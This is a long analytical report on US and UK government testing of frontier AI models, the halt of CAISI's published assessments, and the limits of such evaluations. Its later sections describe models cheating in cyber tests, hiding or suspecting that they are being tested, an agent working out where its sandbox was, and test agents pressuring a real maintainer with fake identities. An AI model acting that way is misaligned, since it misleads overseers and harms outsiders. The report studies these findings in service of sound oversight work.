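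CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, but it based this finding on a comparison with only one American model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The finding doesn't show whether V3.1 costs more than the full GPT-5.

The gap was wider on security. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions, an attack known as agent hijacking. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The summary does not give the rates, so a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious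 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test covered only that party's narratives, so it could not show whether American models favour the US government's.

### Four more Chinese models

CAISI's later findings were more mixed. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It also found that the model agreed, on average, with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked about them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the September results because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

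To arrive at its May 2026 estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, CAISI combined results from many benchmarks with an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from the design of exams. The method treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

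1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). CAISI converted abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by about ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

"Eight months behind" is an average that hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it solved an estimated 32% of the tasks on CAISI's main cyber benchmark, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

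CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. This was the opposite of its finding on cost for V3.1. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because it was the only American model it found that was about as capable as DeepSeek V4 and not much more expensive per token.

CAISI next assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. GLM-5.2 also did much better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. CAISI picked the most promising of 31 public hijacking attacks for each of 12 combinations of malicious task and delivery method, and none of the chosen attacks ever succeeded. An automated search for attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 had to try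 more attacks than it did against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. The model refused most openly malicious cyber questions, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that asked for working exploits without overtly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

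On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. This gave defenders some warning before anyone could download the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

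On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (95% Wilson interval 2% to 40%). The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks.

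### Measurement and trade policy

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". NIST quoted him as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department, whose own testers evaluated the model, also had an interest in the results, because unfavourable findings could support restrictions on Chinese AI. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, citing Axios, reports that the department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have stopped Americans from using their software without a licence.

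Criticism of CAISI's purpose predates its evaluations. Two weeks after Lutnick announced the centre's new mandate, Oduro (2025) argued in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* that the mandate put industry and American competitiveness ahead of the concerns of academics and civil society, such as discrimination by AI systems. CAISI's choice of models since then fits her argument. All five assessments are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. The last public reports devoted to an American model seem to be those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, from 2024.

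But the measurements themselves seem to have been fair. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was often cheaper than its American equivalent and that none of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, findings it could have left out if it had wanted to discredit Chinese models. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly. UK AISI's separate estimates for open-weight models are broadly consistent with CAISI's.

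The comparison of safeguards is easier to dispute. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including any classifiers. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that the developers add to their online services, and acknowledged that those services might give different results. This is the right comparison for a company that hosts a Chinese model itself, but it may exaggerate the difference for one that uses the developer's service.

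On balance, the measurements look reasonably sound. Political influence is easier to see in Lutnick's comments and in CAISI's choice of models to assess. The findings do not seem to have determined trade policy, since SAN reported that officials who feared harm to innovation had defeated the proposals to restrict Chinese models.

### The halt, in order

Some of the events of 2026 are on the public record, while others depend on people who would not give their names.

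| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI's director, Collin Burns, leaves after four days | Several news reports; no official reason |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on testing advanced models | On the record |
| The following week | Officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| July | CAISI publishes assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | On the record |
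| 20 July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | Confirmed |
| Early August | The White House completes the testing framework | A White House official; text not released |
| August | Congress asks why the reports have stopped | News report |
| October | CAISI becomes CAISSI | On the record |
| 8 November | Staff are reported to be answering informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

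The executive order asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the government implemented the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

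The newspaper's sources described a struggle over who should control model testing. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to play a bigger part. Other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The sources also said that the White House had made CAISI remove an announcement from May about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. These details need some caution because people in a dispute may tell reporters only the part that helps them. But a national-security memo that the White House published the same week supports the general picture, as its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

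#### Directors

CAISI's leadership was unstable during the dispute. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and SAN attributed his removal to those ties. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February, after it refused to loosen its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they saw the removal as part of this feud. The government may also have worried about a conflict of interest, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models, but it could have addressed that by keeping Burns out of those tests.

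Fall took over in April and resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). SAN counts him as the third head of testing to leave in about a year. The director of NIST has since been the centre's acting head, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). An acting head who also runs NIST is probably less able to defend CAISI's right to publish than a permanent director would be.

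#### The unpublished framework

The order also required a framework for the voluntary tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the White House shared a draft with the leading developers in late July and received their comments. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, like the body that oversees American stockbrokers. That would make CAISI's role even less certain.

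A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun. The tests measure how well advanced models can carry out cyber-attacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* notes that the administration did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The public could not read the rules for testing the models, although the models' developers had been able to comment on them.

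Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The dispute had become a lawsuit by 3 September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) mentions in its headline an allegation that the framework could be used to hide corruption. Nobody outside government can test that claim without the framework's text. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

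#### Congress and the White House

In August, Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports, according to the Associated Press. A 3 August letter from five Democratic senators, however, was mainly about the government's restrictions on access to advanced models, including the June limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had also restricted GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators argued that sudden decisions by a "black-box" process would drive customers to Chinese models. They also noted that many questions about the testing framework remained open, and called on Congress to put a public framework into law.

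Two former officials told Associated Press, for its report of 8 November, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, but said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CAISI officially remains part of the Commerce Department, and Associated Press gave no example of the White House changing a test result. Critics worry about what the arrangement would make possible.

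### What stopped and what continued

If the sources described the June instruction correctly, it did not stop publication immediately. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July on its cover but includes a stock market figure for 17 July, so it must have come out at least five weeks after the executive order. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, three days after Fall resigned. The institutes updated it on 12 August, and NIST still listed it among its news that month.

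The instruction may have covered only American models, officials may have approved these two reports as exceptions, or the sources may have overstated how strict it was. The public record does not show which explanation is right. The assessments stopped appearing after July, and none seems to have come out by early December. The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the executive order. August, when the framework was completed, would have been an obvious time to lift it, unless the administration counts the later talks with developers as part of the implementation.

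The change was smaller for American models than it sounds, because CAISI had published no full assessment of one since 2024. But its reports on Chinese models also gave the public useful figures for American ones. For example, the GLM-5.2 report shows that Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available flags on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 captured 41%. CAISI obtained those scores with some safeguards switched off, which requires the developers' help.

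The centre continued to publish other work. On 16 October it released guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, and later that month it released a chemistry benchmark made with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Associated Press was therefore too broad in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research. These publications help others test models or respond to incidents, but a hospital or bank cannot learn from them what the centre found when it tested a particular model.

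In June, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The public does not know whether CAISI has tested the newest American models since then.

### The arguments over secrecy

The administration has not publicly explained why the assessments stopped, so the case for secrecy has to rely on general arguments. A foreign intelligence service could use a detailed assessment of an unreleased American model to decide whether the model is worth stealing. A rival government could also learn how far behind its own models are, or which kinds of attack American agencies consider most dangerous.

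These reasons apply much less strongly to Chinese open-weight models, and American companies that use them need to know their weaknesses. The two July assessments would fit a policy of keeping quiet about American models while continuing to warn about Chinese ones, but that would not explain why no more assessments followed. Keeping quiet about American models also protects less than it might, because foreign governments can read UK AISI's published results for several of them, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

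The main argument against secrecy is that it removes a check on developers. The Associated Press compared AI with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests. The agency shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The developers are also promoting private evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would still play. If the government also keeps its results private, the public will depend mostly on the developers' accounts and on foreign institutes.

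Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter justifies secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He said decisions this important should be explained in public. His objection would apply even if the secret tests were excellent, because people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the evidence for it.

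Critics also worry about independence because officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The industry is divided about CAISI. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, while David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that CAISI is lenient, since developers may prefer technical staff they know to security officials who might delay a release.

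Some people think the new arrangement could help CAISI, because a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps more funding, which it badly needs. An independent unit provides little check if nobody listens to it and it cannot afford thorough tests. But extra money would mainly improve what the government knows, and the public would benefit only if CAISI could publish again.

Keeping the centre at the Commerce Department would not guarantee its independence, since Lutnick had already put a political slant on the DeepSeek findings there. A legal duty to publish would probably protect it better. In their letter, the senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. CAISI could use the same format for model assessments, publishing the main result and keeping dangerous details in the annex.

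Congress may soon have more power to demand answers. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described incoming committee chairs as eager to investigate AI companies and the government's use of technology. Party leaders had not yet decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Any committee with subpoena power could demand the instruction to CAISI, if a written copy exists, and find out whether it covered all models or only American ones.

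## How far can the assessments be relied on?

CAISI's assessments have been halted, so most of what governments still tell the public about frontier models comes from UK AISI. How far readers can rely on its findings depends first on whether the model passed or failed.

### What success and failure prove

A single genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the evaluators may have given the model poor tools, too few tokens or a badly worded prompt. Failures can also become outdated within weeks. Mythos Preview did not finish the Cooling Tower range in April 2026, but a newer checkpoint did in May. UK AISI has since shown that raising the usual computing limits changes agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of progress.

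If an evaluator gets past a safeguard, it is weak, at least until the developer repairs it, but if nobody does, the safeguard may be strong or the evaluators may have stopped too soon. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that UK AISI's red team (staff who play the part of attackers) needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. If such a team had a 10% chance of success in each hour, it would have a 53% chance of finding nothing in six hours, but only a 1.5% chance of finding nothing in 40. A report that evaluators found no jailbreak therefore means little unless it also gives the hours they spent.

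Results also depend on the form of the attack. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model that refuses a hundred separate requests might still comply during a long conversation.

When an institute reports "no serious risk found", it can only mean that one version of a model, with certain tools and a certain budget, did not show certain dangerous abilities. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. For example, suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a bank's network unaided, and a test finds nothing. If p is the initial probability and d is the chance that the test would have revealed the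 ability, the probability after the test is

p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The institute could use the same sentence whether d is 90%, 50% or 10%. The officials' estimate should fall from 20% to about 2% if d is 90%, and to 11% if d is 50%. If d is only 10%, it should fall to 18%, so they have learned almost nothing.

Estimating d is difficult because evaluators seldom have a model that they know is hiding an ability. UK AISI tried something close to this in an auditing game, in which one team gave models a hidden flaw and another team looked for it. It used the game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Developers also make claims about d. Anthropic's reassurance about Mythos Preview is only as strong as its argument that its assessment would probably have caught the model if it had been coherently misaligned. A post on the blog of Redwood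 Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses this argument.

These assessments do not certify that a model is safe. The Semafor opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compared today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and argued that there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as "safe".

### Tests that the strongest models always pass

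A test can measure progress only while some models fail it. In 2024, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each. Mythos Preview solved all of them on the first attempt, according to Failure First's *Mythos system card analysis*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's figures. In the statistical model that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, a perfect score gives no finite best estimate of an AI model's ability, because higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely.

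UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its newest cyber range, Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who heads UK AISI, told reporters he had expected this series of tests to last much longer, TRT Haber reported.

Evaluators can still distinguish between two models with perfect scores by comparing their time and cost. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These medians are a better guide to typical performance than the five hours and $50 given in other news reports, which probably come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

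The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new institute should ensure that the country was not "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The Jakarta Post used the same phrase to describe the institute's reaction to the results on Zero Energy. But the institute was surprised by how long the test would last, and the prime minister received the findings before he spoke about AI on 30 November, which is roughly what the founders wanted. By then, however, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks.

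### Networks without defenders

UK AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since better agent software, a larger budget or human help could have improved the results. But the models could do worse against a real organisation, which has people watching its network.

Even mediocre defenders can greatly reduce the chance that a long attack goes unnoticed. If they had a 2% chance of noticing each step, an attack of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, would go unnoticed 52% of the time. At 10% per step, it would go unnoticed 3% of the time. This calculation simplifies real attacks, because some steps are much easier to notice than others and defenders may notice an attack without stopping it.

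Zero Energy also differs from ordinary networks in ways that could make it harder to attack. It is small and has no real users or old, neglected systems, which often give intruders an easy way in. It lacks the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. The absence of defenders makes the test easier than a real attack, while the tidy network may make it harder, and nobody can tell from the test which effect is larger.

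Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the NCSC, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reported. But given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he considered it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### Short access and models that recognise a test

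Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a pre-deployment test lasts. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on connected systems had been hard to test in so short a time. The think tank concluded that pre-release testing is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control, and that developers should rely more on gradual release and monitoring during use.

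An outside institute may have even less time, or none. UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, and reportedly none to Opus 5.5, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

More time would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI excluded tasks in which Astra mentioned a test, but this would miss any in which it suspected one without writing that down. Failure First puts the rate of such unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview at about 29%.

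The resulting error is larger the more often the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 29% of test runs, evaluators will measure a rate of about 3.6%, which is fairly close to the true rate. If it is suspicious in 90% of runs, they will measure 0.5%. The second case may be more realistic for staged scenarios with an obvious temptation, which evaluators use to look for serious misbehaviour.

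It is hard to make tests more convincing because agents can investigate their surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

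Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in evaluations built by an outside partner. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude's actions had real effects, but such incidents are poor evidence of what a model would do if it knew its targets were real.

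### Cheating

A model's success on a test shows ability only if the model did the task as intended. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models try to cheat in cyber tests. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task, and also served as a shortcut to the goal. The label does not imply that a model meant to deceive. The institute examined 475 runs for each of five models and found that all five models tried to cheat. The table gives the rates from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

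| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

UK AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the automated monitor that searched the runs may have missed some attempts. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more. In the table, all three OpenAI models have higher rates than both Anthropic models, which is consistent with this view. But five models from two developers are too few to rule out a link with capability.

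The rates count attempts, many of which failed, so they do not show by how much cheating raises a score. For that, one needs to know how often it works and goes unnoticed. If a model honestly solves a share r of the tasks, and gets away with cheating on a share c of those it would otherwise fail, its reported score is

r + (1 − r)c

If a model has a 10% chance of passing by cheating on any task it can't solve honestly, it would score 91% when it honestly solves 90% of the tasks, which hardly matters. It would score 37% when it honestly solves 30%, and 10% when it solves none. A model that can't solve a task would also have a 65% chance of at least one false success in ten independent attempts. Cheating therefore distorts results most on the hardest tasks, where an institute may want to announce that a model has succeeded for the first time.

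To check for cheating, UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no cheating has inflated these results. This is good practice, but the reviewers would be equally confident if they had missed a cheat. They can't rely on asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' reasoning isn't enough either, because Opus 4.7 wrote none for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder.

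Checking by hand also takes time, which evaluators often lack before a release. UK AISI warned that faster release cycles could make thorough checks difficult. It also noted that cheating had significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### The incident in UK AISI's own tests

A week after publishing the cheating study, UK AISI found that agents in another of its cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

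The report also helps show whether Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour than the other models. Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). Both of Sol's actions came from that one run. The five other models did not exceed their scope in any of their 44 runs. The difference is suggestive, but the runs were not independent, because some agents used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

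UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour of the alert staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. OpenAI says UK AISI informed it six days later, on 3 August. The public report came out the next day.

Prevention was much weaker. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. UK AISI was not monitoring the evaluation with purpose-built tools, so agents could act for up to three days before general network monitoring detected them. UK AISI admitted all this, and that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

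UK AISI had also had an earlier warning. In the cheating study, it described an agent that faced a misconfigured, unsolvable task and used an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The institute tightened its security afterwards, but evidently not enough to prevent the July incident.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the NCSC. It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors evaluations while they run, and it has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Completing the first phase of the work allowed it to resume most of its evaluation activity.

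### Harm to outsiders and the value of disclosure

Critics argue that evaluators can cause the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent. *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, an article in the Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI, accepted that realistic tests are necessary but objected to experiments on other people's systems. It recommended starting with simulated networks, then moving to authorised targets with decoy data, and allowing contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases.

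UK AISI's incident was not isolated. In October 2026, agents in an alignment test involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed a research organisation's website and impersonated its staff, but did not get access to private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The people affected by such incidents may not notice them. Two of the organisations involved in Anthropic's incidents did not detect the activity until Anthropic told them, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media.

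The criticism is largely right about UK AISI's July test. The absence of known harm is a weak defence, because the institute itself wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Those people had not agreed to take part. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a related warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, that it will not be enough to rely on detection after an incident.

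The public report is still valuable. It gave other evaluators specific mistakes to look for in their own tests, and it lets outsiders criticise UK AISI in detail. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic thanked UK AISI for its leadership. An institute that publishes its own errors also gives readers some reason to trust that it isn't hiding unwelcome findings about models. But the account is UK AISI's own, so its plan for an independent review by METR matters.

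UK AISI has now disclosed set-up errors in the July test, in the unsolvable task from the cheating study and in the router of Zero Energy. Some of these errors made a task harder and others made it easier, so similar faults could have raised or lowered the institute's other published scores. The SC Media commentary proposes recording the exact configuration of every evaluation, so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months later can tell which runs it affected. UK AISI was already searching its past evaluations for agents that had misbehaved unnoticed, and it could use such records to check for faulty scores as well.

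Making tests safer can also make them less accurate. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to use secure sandboxes without internet access and to check whether tasks are solvable. The security company Irregular, which built evaluations involved in several of the summer's incidents, argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. A model that fails offline might succeed with access to public tools and documentation, so failures under the new rules will be harder to interpret. A simulated internet, like the one UK AISI used to test Astra, can safely restore some realism, but it gives the model another way to detect that it is being tested.
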